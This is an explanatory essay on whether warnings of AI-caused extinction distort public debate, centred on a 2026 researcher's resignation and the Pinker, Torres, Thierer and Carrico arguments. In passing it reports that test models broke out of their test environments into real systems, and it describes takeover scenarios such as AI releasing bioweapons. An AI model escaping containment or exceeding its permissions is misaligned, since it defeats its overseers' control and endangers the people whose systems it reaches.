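# Warnings of Technological Catastrophe and the Charge That They Distort Public Debate

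## What the charge is and what it does not settle

Fearmongering means stirring up more fear than the facts warrant, whether from carelessness or for gain. People who warn that a new technology could end or cripple humanity often face this charge. Their accusers say these warnings mislead the public, draw attention away from harm the technology is already doing, or serve interests the speaker does not disclose. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and critics of genetic engineering and nanotechnology faced similar accusations. Since 2023 most of the argument has been about artificial intelligence (AI), and a resignation in September 2026 put nearly every part of it in the news within a week.

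### The Coxon resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at the rival company OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, and "self-improving" means that it builds its own successors. Most reports repeated his claim that AI "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that the people building it "earnestly believe" this. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported his further statements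 that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

Elsewhere in the thread, Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understand the risks well but carry on because they think no competitor would be as careful if it got there first. Nolan (2026) reports both passages in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he objected that the work is inadequate given the pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

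The thread spread fast. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) put its reach at more than 100 million people overnight. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with Coxon for the news site Axios, reported more than 115 million views on the evening of 9 September, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million a day later. X can count the same reader more than once, so the number of people who saw the post is smaller than the number of views, and nobody outside the company knows by how much. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, thought it might be the first such warning to reach the mainstream. One reason she gave was its timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer that models under test had broken out of their test environments and into real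 computer systems.

Unusually, colleagues agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Senator Bernie Sanders also backed Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

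Coxon's admirers saw him as a whistleblower, the word in Mills's headline, who had made a financial sacrifice by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Within about two days, critics had formed the opposite view. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" and dismissed the worry as fear of data centres and of change, expressed in one well-written tweet. *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, 杨's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives Michael's remarks at length. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Hallas (2026), in *What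 you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, uses the word "fearmongering" to summarise how Trump had dismissed concerns about AI in general.

Writers on the left were just as critical. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), described extinction warnings as a way of telling investors how important the product is. A Republican White House and a socialist magazine rejected the same warnings within days of each other, for largely different reasons.

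### From a definition to a public dispute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the kind of danger Coxon had in mind its usual name, "existential risk". In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a locality or the whole world) and by whether the victims can endure and recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he kept both parts of the definition but reworded the second as the permanent and drastic destruction of life's potential "for desirable future development".

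News reports tend to drop the second half of the definition, which extends existential risk beyond extinction. A world government that froze all progress for good, or a stable global tyranny, could count as an existential catastrophe even with everyone still alive. A war that killed a billion people might not count if the survivors rebuilt. Coxon and Hubinger wrote about extinction, while Marks was a little more careful and wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

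For years this was the work of a few academics. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI to general readers. Existential-risk advocacy grew as money came in from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given sum can do the most good. Existential-risk advocates argue and campaign publicly for governments and voters to make such risks a priority.

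On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen, which is presumably why people who disagreed on all four could sign it. Readers therefore had nothing to check the claim against, and critics have made the same complaint about warnings ever since.

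By 2026 the dispute had moved into party politics. In July, by Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A week after Coxon's thread, Trump called the risks of AI a hoax and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

### Four questions inside one word

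People who call a warning fearmongering may be answering any of four questions, and often they don't notice which:

- Is the danger real?
- Does the warning go beyond its evidence?
- What does the warning do to public debate?
- Why does the speaker give it?

Michael was mostly answering the question about the danger. He thinks that markets, industry cooperation and talks with government can contain whatever harm AI may do. Forlini's complaint is about evidence, Lennard's is about debate, and Seymour's starts from motive. Jones (2026) combines all three within a page of *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign Pull the Plug, saying that Coxon offered no evidence, that the coverage "dilutes our judgment", and that the whole thing is self-promotion. Jones calls this criti-hype, a term for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and spreads them by presenting them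 as dangers. Each of the three complaints may be right, but none is a reason to believe the others.

Whether a danger is real is a separate question from whether a warning gives good evidence for it. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of a storm isn't shown to be wrong by a dry day, and someone who predicts a storm every morning will eventually be right without ever having had grounds for it. Similarly, Coxon could be right about superintelligence and still have written a thread that gives strangers no good reason to believe him. This is roughly the view of Forlini, who wrote that Coxon named no project a regulator could stop, published no emails or screenshots, and proposed no law. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners. That is consistent with the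 statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" if racing is itself irresponsible, but many readers will have taken the statement as testimony about specific misconduct.

Jones goes too far in the other direction by writing that there is no evidence at all. Marks pointed to models from more than one developer that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked. Those incidents show that current systems sometimes act well outside their instructions, but they are far from showing that a later system could or would kill everyone. People should be arguing about the gap between that evidence and the claim of catastrophe.

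A sincere warning can also mislead. Coxon may have meant every word of "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the phrase fits a probability of 1 percent as well as one of 60 percent, and a frightened reader will probably assume a high one. Hubinger, who called the statement correct, put the probability at more than 10 percent, over a period that runs to 2036. Someone who holds that view may still think survival is much more likely. VandeHei and Allen opened their report by saying that three researchers were warning of destruction this decade; further down they wrote that nobody is warning of an imminent high-level threat, and that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Both passages are defensible, but readers who stopped at the headline took away only the first.

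A warning's effect on public debate is also a separate question from its accuracy. Forlini expected Coxon's post to produce more anxiety than change, and that criticism would stand even if Coxon turned out to be right about everything. An overstated warning may also do some good, for example if it gets a town to repair its levee before a flood.

Whether a warning is true does not depend on the motives of the person giving it. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of house fires, but the danger of fire is real. Similarly, AI companies may stand to gain from looking powerful, or from rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but that does not make their warnings false. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which removes one possible motive, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. If motive were enough to discredit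 a claim, it would discredit his critics' claims too. Musk owns a competing AI company. Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court, after declaring it a threat to the military's supply chain, and has moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

Still, talk of motive is not always a fallacy. Hardly anyone outside the companies can examine an unreleased model, so the public has to rely on testimony. VandeHei and Allen's reason for listening to insiders is that they see systems that others don't. How much a warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if disaster is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a listener starts at 5 percent, the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that insiders would warn with probability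 0.8 if disaster were coming and 0.2 if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate to about 17 percent. If hopes for the share price would lead insiders to warn with probability 0.8 in either case, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. A motive to warn regardless can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but it gives nobody a reason to lower their estimate of the danger.

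This helps in assessing the more elaborate accusations against Coxon. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who found that accounts belonging to people already worried about extinction had amplified the thread in its first minutes, and that the funders behind their network include investors in Anthropic. Thayer inferred a well-financed operation to help Democrats regulate AI. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) alleges that Coxon belonged to an organised group of believers before he took either job. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, still calls Coxon's "doomerism", a critics' label for the belief that AI will probably cause extinction, "heartfelt". These are allegations, and any campaign tries to organise publicity. But if Goertzel has the history right, Coxon might have resigned in alarm whatever he saw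 at work, and his resignation would be weaker evidence about conditions inside the companies than it seemed. That history would not show that he was insincere, or settle whether AI is dangerous.

### Five positions

Five positions recur in this debate. Some critics hold that frightening people about the future is itself harmful. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander have publicly disagreed about this. Other critics object that catastrophe narratives, public accounts of how a technology could lead to mass death, collapse or extinction, present imagined machines as settled facts and draw attention away from present politics. Seymour and many others argue that extinction warnings serve the companies that issue them. Advocates reply that the danger is serious enough to justify warning people before anyone can be certain, even at the risk of looking foolish later. Some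 people accept the danger but want to change its framing, meaning the words, scenarios and numbers that advocates use to present it.

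## The case that frightening people about the future does harm

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gave this case its best-known form in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which uses long-run figures for health, wealth and violence to argue that life has been getting better. In the chapter "Existential Threats", he argues that predictions of doom are themselves harmful, even when the people making them are sincere. In an essay adapted from part of the book, which opens with "Doomsday is hot", he complains that a list of terrors that once included overpopulation, pollution and nuclear war now includes nanobots and robots that enslave us. He accepts that the planet faces threats but disputes the idea that telling people they are doomed will make them safer.

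Émile P. Torres, who was then writing books on existential risk and has since become one of the field's harshest critics, went through Pinker's chapter almost sentence by sentence in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* (2018). Torres found that at least two quotations near the start of the chapter no longer meant what their writers had intended. A more useful objection is that Pinker presents the subject as a contest between optimists and pessimists, when someone can expect a wonderful future and, for that reason, want to spend a good deal on not losing it.

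### Alarms that cause the damage

Pinker begins with false alarms that led governments to act dangerously. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The gap did not exist, but Pinker says fear of it set off the nuclear build-up of the 1960s. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its leaders said they could not wait for proof that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons. Pinker adds that nuclear states refuse to rule out striking first partly because they want the option of a nuclear response to other feared catastrophes, such as a biological attack.

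The worse the outcome people fear, the more they will risk to avoid even a small chance of it, and if they fear the end of everything, hardly any countermeasure looks too extreme. The debate about AI already provides an example. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes a 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants the whole world to stop training large AI systems. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. A war might be the lesser evil if he is right about AI, but if he is wrong, anyone who followed his advice would have risked nuclear war to prevent a catastrophe that was not going to happen.

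Few warnings come with a demand as drastic as an invasion, though. Coxon's supporters mostly wanted a pause or a slower pace, which would cost money and delay some useful inventions if the alarm turned out to be false. In Pinker's two main cases the alarm was about an enemy, so the obvious remedy was a weapon. I expect his argument to apply best to warnings about a rival, and there are such warnings about AI too. Coxon said worried staff at Anthropic carried on because they believed a competitor would be less careful. In that case fear of catastrophe feeds a race, which is roughly what Pinker was worried about.

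### A limited supply of worry

Pinker also argues that people have only so much money, brainpower and capacity for worry. Climate change and nuclear war are unmistakable dangers that will take enormous effort to deal with. He thinks that listing them alongside killer nanobots makes them seem less urgent, because most people can't tell a small probability from a tiny one. They judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, and a film plot is very easy to picture, so they end up worrying no more about the genuine hazard than about the science fiction.

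In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2018) sympathised with the worry about resources but thought it circular. Money for AI safety is wasted if AI is safe and well spent if it isn't, so, he argued, a shortage of money can't show that the risk is not serious. Nor do the many mistakes of past forecasters discredit every later forecast. Freitas-Groff asked only for "at least some" resources, perhaps modest ones.

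Torres made a similar argument. Pinker had written that nobody can put a meaningful number on very rare events, and that all we know is that very bad things can happen. Torres thought that was already enough to justify modest spending on finding out more. Torres also denied that the events in question are so rare, citing an informal survey by the Future of Humanity Institute in which the median expert gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction before 2100. I don't think the survey is strong evidence, since people who choose to study extinction were probably more worried about it than most to begin with. But the likelihood of these events matters, because the argument about dilution works only if the exotic dangers are much less likely than the familiar ones, and the two sides dispute whether that is true of AI.

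### Despair

Pinker thinks the worst effect is on people who conclude that nothing can help, because they then see no reason to give up fossil fuels or press a government to rethink its nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that we should concentrate on looking after ourselves and those we love. He quotes the environmental communicator Elin Kelsey, who says a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they get older. He borrows the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's idea of "collapse anxiety", a fear of civilisation imploding that supposedly keeps Americans from enjoying their prosperity. He complains that few writers on technological risk give much thought to what their "drumbeat of doom" does to readers.

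Torres calls that last complaint unfair. Bostrom had written in one of the field's founding papers that the aim was not to wallow in gloom but to look soberly at what could go wrong. Other researchers, including Toby Ord and Max Tegmark, had stressed "existential hope", a sense of how good the future could be. Torres had also warned in a book about what Jennifer Jacquet calls the "anthropocebo effect", a pessimism that makes people accept human destruction as inevitable. Torres defends the writers' intentions reasonably well, but also concedes that they fear the same effect Pinker does.

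Torres has the stronger argument about the evidence for that effect. Easterbrook offers no data for collapse anxiety. The survey found that the same people held two opinions, but it can't show whether the first produced the second. A person who already cared mainly about family might find a grim forecast convenient. The source of the figure about Australian children also reports that 44 percent worried about the future impact of climate change and 43 percent about pollution. Torres found this rather encouraging, because fear "can also be a great motivator", and suggested that people who worry about the end of the world may recycle more, fly less and vote for politicians who think past the next election.

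But Torres has little evidence for that either. The main evidence is Torres's own experience of taking up the subject out of fear of what humanity stood to lose. Someone whom the same fear had discouraged from acting would not have written a long reply to Pinker, so people who wrote one are not a representative sample of how fear affects people.

Pinker's case also contains a tension that Torres does not press. He uses the missile gap and Iraq to show that fear makes people do too much, but his argument about fatalism is that fear makes them do nothing. Both can be true if alarm affects governments differently from citizens, or if people act when they see a remedy and give up when they don't. But Pinker needs to say which response to expect from which warning, because otherwise he can count any reaction as harm.

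A few lines later Pinker remarks that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Torres calls this a contradiction, because it follows several paragraphs about emotions. I read it as a large concession. If the danger is real and warnings do discourage people, it would be odd to want the warnings to stop. Those giving them should do it differently, for instance by telling people what could still be done.

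### The rewards of gloom

Pinker argues that sensible people exaggerate dangers because doing so helps their reputations. Those who spread fear look serious and responsible, he writes, while those who stay measured look complacent and naive. In *The Secret behind One of the Greatest Success Stories*, an interview with the journalist Gareth Cook, he calls this a "market for gloom" in which prophets and pundits win "instant gravitas" by warning of doomsday. He made the same point on a visit to his old university in Montreal. *It's not as bad as you think* (McCabe, 2018) reports him saying that people appreciate the candour of a speaker who tells them the world is going to hell, but give a funny look to one who says things aren't so bad.

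Experts who estimate the chance of extinction are giving a personal judgement, and Pinker thinks the market for gloom pushes their estimates up. He thinks two biases have the same effect: the availability bias, which leads people to overestimate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind, and the negativity bias, which leads them to give bad news more weight than good. If he is right, expert warnings are weaker evidence of danger than they seem.

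Torres checked the source Pinker cites for the claim about inflated estimates, six pages of Pinker's earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, and reports that neither bias appears there. Those pages are mostly about the statistics of terrorist attacks. Torres then lists biases that would make estimates too low. One is the observation selection effect. Nobody is left to record an extinction, so every species that looks back at its own history will find that it has survived so far, however dangerous that history was. Others are overconfidence and what the philosopher Günther Anders called "apocalyptic blindness", an inability to imagine a bad end that he blamed on the belief in progress.

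Neither list is much help, because knowing that there are biases in both directions doesn't show which are stronger. The point about reputation is more promising because it is easier to check, and the autumn of 2026 doesn't fit it well. Coxon won admirers, but he drew at least as much ridicule, some of it from very powerful people. Scepticism wins approval too, and what earns a reputation for seriousness probably depends on the audience. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pinker's view that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from biology, psychology and the history of technology, and adds that the blog's own view was "not far from his".

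Pinker also compares modern warnings with religious prophecy, from the Hebrew prophets to men with sandwich boards, and gives the Y2K computer bug as his example of scientists making the same mistake. He quotes Eric Zencey, who wrote that there is "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because living in the last days gives one's life historical meaning. When Torres wrote to Zencey, he replied that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that he was tired of people using them to deny an ecological crisis. This is embarrassing for Pinker, although the observation might be true whatever Zencey meant by it. Torres's more substantial answer is that a prophet claims revelation, while a climate scientist or a virologist has data and models that others can examine. That settles the comparison for climate change, but the sceptic has more of a point about superintelligence,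 because nobody has built one yet and there is much less to examine.

### Technopanics and the rules they produce

While Pinker is mainly interested in how fear affects minds, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, is interested in how it affects law. He set out his theory in a 2013 law-review article, when the worries were about the internet, and applied it to AI in 2024 with the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute.

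Thierer begins with the technopanic, an intense public fear of a new technology that is out of proportion to the evidence. Two kinds of rhetoric feed it. In a fear appeal, a speaker tells listeners to accept some measure or suffer something terrible. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as bigger or closer than a disinterested observer would find it. Thierer took the term from political scientists, who had used it to describe the case for invading Iraq, so his argument and Pinker's have a common origin. Competition among journalists then adds to the panic. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues trace how coverage of AI in early 2023 moved from copyright and cheating at school to a *Times* columnist's unsettling conversation with a Microsoft chatbot, and by June to a *Time* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

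Legislators who read the same headlines and have the worst case in mind tend to favour precaution, requiring developers to show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it. Nobody can show that for a tool with thousands of possible uses, so in practice the rule becomes a long delay or a ban. Thierer argues that the result is services that never appear, higher prices, slower growth and the loss of what people would have learned by trying the technology. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody misses an invention that never existed. He would rather let people experiment and repair the damage as it comes to light.

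Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors write that calling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless, that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats", and that many critics of AI make measured arguments. But the definition they quote from Thierer's 2013 article covers "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, and it doesn't require the response to be disproportionate. Public anger over leaded petrol was also intense, and it was justified. Anyone who calls a fear a panic has to examine the evidence to show that the fear exceeds it, and the label adds nothing to that examination.

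The 2024 paper also documents rhetoric much better than consequences. Its examples are extreme. Besides Yudkowsky, they include Michael Cuenco, a magazine editor who wanted an indefinite ban on AI and named it after a holy war against computers in the *Dune* novels. But the link from such essays to actual law rests on the claim that they "can motivate" policymakers to pass rules that "could chill" innovation. Three years after the *Time* cover, the president of the United States was calling the risks of AI a hoax. Thierer's mechanism may still be at work in state legislatures or in Europe, but anyone who argues that fear leads to strict rules has to explain why so much fear had produced so little regulation in Washington.

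A deeper problem is that "repair the damage as it comes to light" works only if somebody is around afterwards to do the repairing. That is true of most technologies, and for them the advice is good. Cars killed people, and governments added seat belts and speed limits. But Bostrom defined existential risks as the ones for which that condition fails. So whether Thierer's approach suits advanced AI depends on whether the machines could cause the catastrophe people fear, and that doesn't depend on how loudly people talk about it.

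### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's thread, Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which one of two endings is human extinction. Pinker declined six days later in the online magazine *Quillette*, under a subtitle that reads like a summary of his position since 2018: "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

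The "may" in that sentence is more cautious than the book was. Pinker also isn't denying that AI is dangerous, which sets him somewhat apart from Trump. The subtitle of his long follow-up of 23 November refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with doom, describing how the machine in *AI 2027* releases biological weapons and hunts down the survivors by drone, and citing Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping people out.

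In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) playfully judges both men in the novelist's voice. Her scorecard credits Pinker with a list of safeguards that includes liability and payment for harm, and with the argument that machines dependent on human-made chips and electricity can't easily dispose of humans. He treats AI as an ordinary hazard that engineers and courts can keep in check, and objects when people describe it as something that will exterminate humanity. Robbins concludes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous, needs regulation and should not be banned. This slightly overstates their agreement, since by her own account Alexander sees only two futures worth having, one in which research on controlling AI succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

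#### What AI can do

Much of the exchange is about what AI can do, and Pinker's record on that question is poor. In *Enlightenment Now* he called worry about AI a modern version of the Y2K bug and wrote that "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law" (the steady doubling of computer power). *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a critical response on the Effective Altruism Forum, read him as saying that human-level AI was too far off to matter much. In 2022 he joined a long email argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker was among those more struck by the model's blunders than by its abilities.

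*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) traces Pinker's doubts about AI by date. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker doubted that AI would get much further. In their 2022 argument, one example was GPT-3's failure to count the trophies on a table after a third was added to two. Alexander said that bigger models would solve the puzzle, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023, Pinker noted that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

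GPT-4 could add the trophies. Alexander writes that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. These results leave no doubt that such systems can reason through hard problems. Pinker, who had warned readers about false alarms, had repeatedly and wrongly reassured them on this point.

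Pinker's more general claim about intelligence is stronger. He holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that what it can know about the world depends on observation and experiment. Alexander answers that common sense is enough: GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and nobody has a good argument for why progress should level off just short of human ability. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. People, primates and even rats that do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

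I think Alexander is right about the trend, but I don't think it fully answers the objection. An intelligent system can get further in mathematics than in any other field without observing anything, so Pinker's limit should matter least there. A machine trying to build a new pathogen would still have to run laboratory experiments to find out what works, and those can go no faster than cells grow. How much that would slow it down is unknown. None of this settles whether a very capable machine would want power. Pinker went on to discuss that question with the podcaster Michael Shermer, according to the summary in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

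The mistaken forecasts of slow AI progress weaken one part of the case against alarm but leave the rest largely intact. In 2018 Pinker complained that exotic dooms use up the worry needed for likely ones. He counted AI among the exotic ones partly because he expected it to improve slowly, so that classification now needs a different defence. But fear can still lead readers to give up and governments to act recklessly, however capable AI becomes, and quick progress, if anything, gives governments more opportunities to do so.

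#### How to argue about it

The other disagreement is about behaviour. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) apologised for any accidental offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and said he had never criticised him publicly or called him names. He wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and stood by "preposterous" as a description of most extinction scenarios, including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips turns human bodies into raw material.

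The distinction is sound, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. In a 2023 statement on *Marginal Revolution*, he said that the people worried about AI shared a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the effective altruism movement, which had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of galaxies full of uploaded minds. That is a claim about how a group thinks. Perhaps some of this is unavoidable, because anyone who argues that warnings do harm is also saying that the people who give them do harm, and those people will take it personally. Pinker's earlier quarrel with Torres had also become personal. In an article for *Salon*, Torres suggested that Pinker might have hidden errors on purpose. The biologist Jerry Coyne quoted that passage with distaste when introducing Pinker's reply in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019).

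Pinker refused the debate because he considered such events a spectator sport. He said they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward the best put-down and depend on who is in the audience. If money was involved, he would rather bet on checkable predictions. Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't wanted one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it to him on stage, asking "Really?" after each sentence.

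Pinker raises a serious concern when he argues that people with large audiences should consider what their warnings do to listeners. In 2018 he looked only at the effects of alarm, but his concern applies equally to ridicule and reassurance. If a famous psychologist tells the public that a danger is preposterous and it turns out to be real, people will have prepared less than they should have, and some who saw the danger will have kept quiet to avoid looking foolish.

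## The case that imagined futures push aside present politics

A warning can do harm without frightening anyone, if people argue about machines nobody has built while a few companies and governments decide what happens to the ones that exist. Critics made this complaint about nanotechnology and life extension years before the present fears about AI. Some of them object to what they call futurology, writing that treats imagined technologies as settled facts that present politics must adapt to. They find this fault in promises to abolish death as well as in predictions of extinction.

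### Technology as destiny

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote perhaps the most sweeping version of this argument. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) begins by claiming that there are only particular tools and techniques, not technology in general. Some are in use, some still need investors and some have been thrown away. Each is useful to some people and not to others. Saying that "technology" is accelerating leaves those people out, along with the research programmes that are slowing down or have failed. Carrico thinks that quarrels between friends and enemies of technology distract from politics because nobody in them has to say who gains from a particular machine and who loses.

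Carrico treats progress the same way. Progress is always towards some end, and people disagree about ends, but futurologists avoid the disagreement by saying that the outcome is coming anyway. In his most practical example, he complains that American senators who wanted to raise the retirement age quoted futurologists on lengthening lives, when the life expectancy of people who work for a living was rising far more slowly. If he is right about the senators, they used imagined medical advances to justify making workers wait longer for their pensions.

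Imagined devices also replace real ones in debate. Carrico says that futurists inflate ordinary questions. Network security and user-friendly software become plans for a friendly superintelligence, access to health care becomes immortality, and the welfare budget becomes machines that will make everything cheap. He notes that the results add up to a God who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. In his view, futurological scenarios are poor science fiction, with scenery but no plot or characters.

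Carrico faults pessimists too. In *The Abolition of Man*, the writer C. S. Lewis feared a class of "Conditioners" who would use science to master human nature. Carrico argues that Lewis could fear them only because he believed their boasts. Critics of AI now call this fault criti-hype.

The essay mentions existential risk only once, next to medical enhancement in a list of interests of the institutions Bostrom helped to found. Carrico grants that Bostrom's papers may be interesting philosophy, but asks whether they are also ideology, signals of membership and promotion for organisations. In a series of Twitter posts, Carrico (2016) sums up the wider theory that futurology gives elites a reassuring story and mortal people a consoling destiny. That theory fits the promise of immortality much better than the prospect of extinction, which few people find consoling.

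In the 2013 essay, Carrico argued that people with money and power decide which machines get built and, separately, that advanced AI was not on its way. Carrico wrote that advanced AI's champions had "always only failed", and that an ever bigger pile of sand was as likely as Moore's Law to produce a superintelligence soon. That description no longer fits AI research, and growth in computing power turned out to matter a great deal. But computing power grew because companies and investors chose to pay for it and governments mostly chose to let them, so the political judgement still holds even though the technical one was wrong.

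Carrico may not have expected the charge of treating superintelligence as destiny to fit people in the AI industry better than some of their critics. A person who campaigns for a pause is saying that people could decide against building superintelligence. The charge fits the story that O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attributes to the industry's "prophets", in which godlike AI is inevitable and only its makers can keep everyone safe. It also fits the Anthropic staff who, by Coxon's account, take the race as given, but it hardly fits Coxon, who resigned and blamed two companies by name.

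### How an "if" goes missing

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described more exactly how an imagined technology comes to influence the present. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about the ethics of nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s the field had attracted ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines. He noticed that many of their arguments began with a possible development and then moved to a consequence that needed attention at once, treating an improbable future as inevitable.

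Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. Even a sceptic can accept that if we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. Nordmann then quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who thinks the treatment is within reach and sees no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing. On this reasoning, anyone who now obstructs the search for the cure, or even doubts aloud that it will succeed in time, is an accomplice to killing, and society has a duty to fund the research, however small the chance that it works. But that duty depends on the assumption that we could stop ageing, which nobody has shown at any step of the argument.

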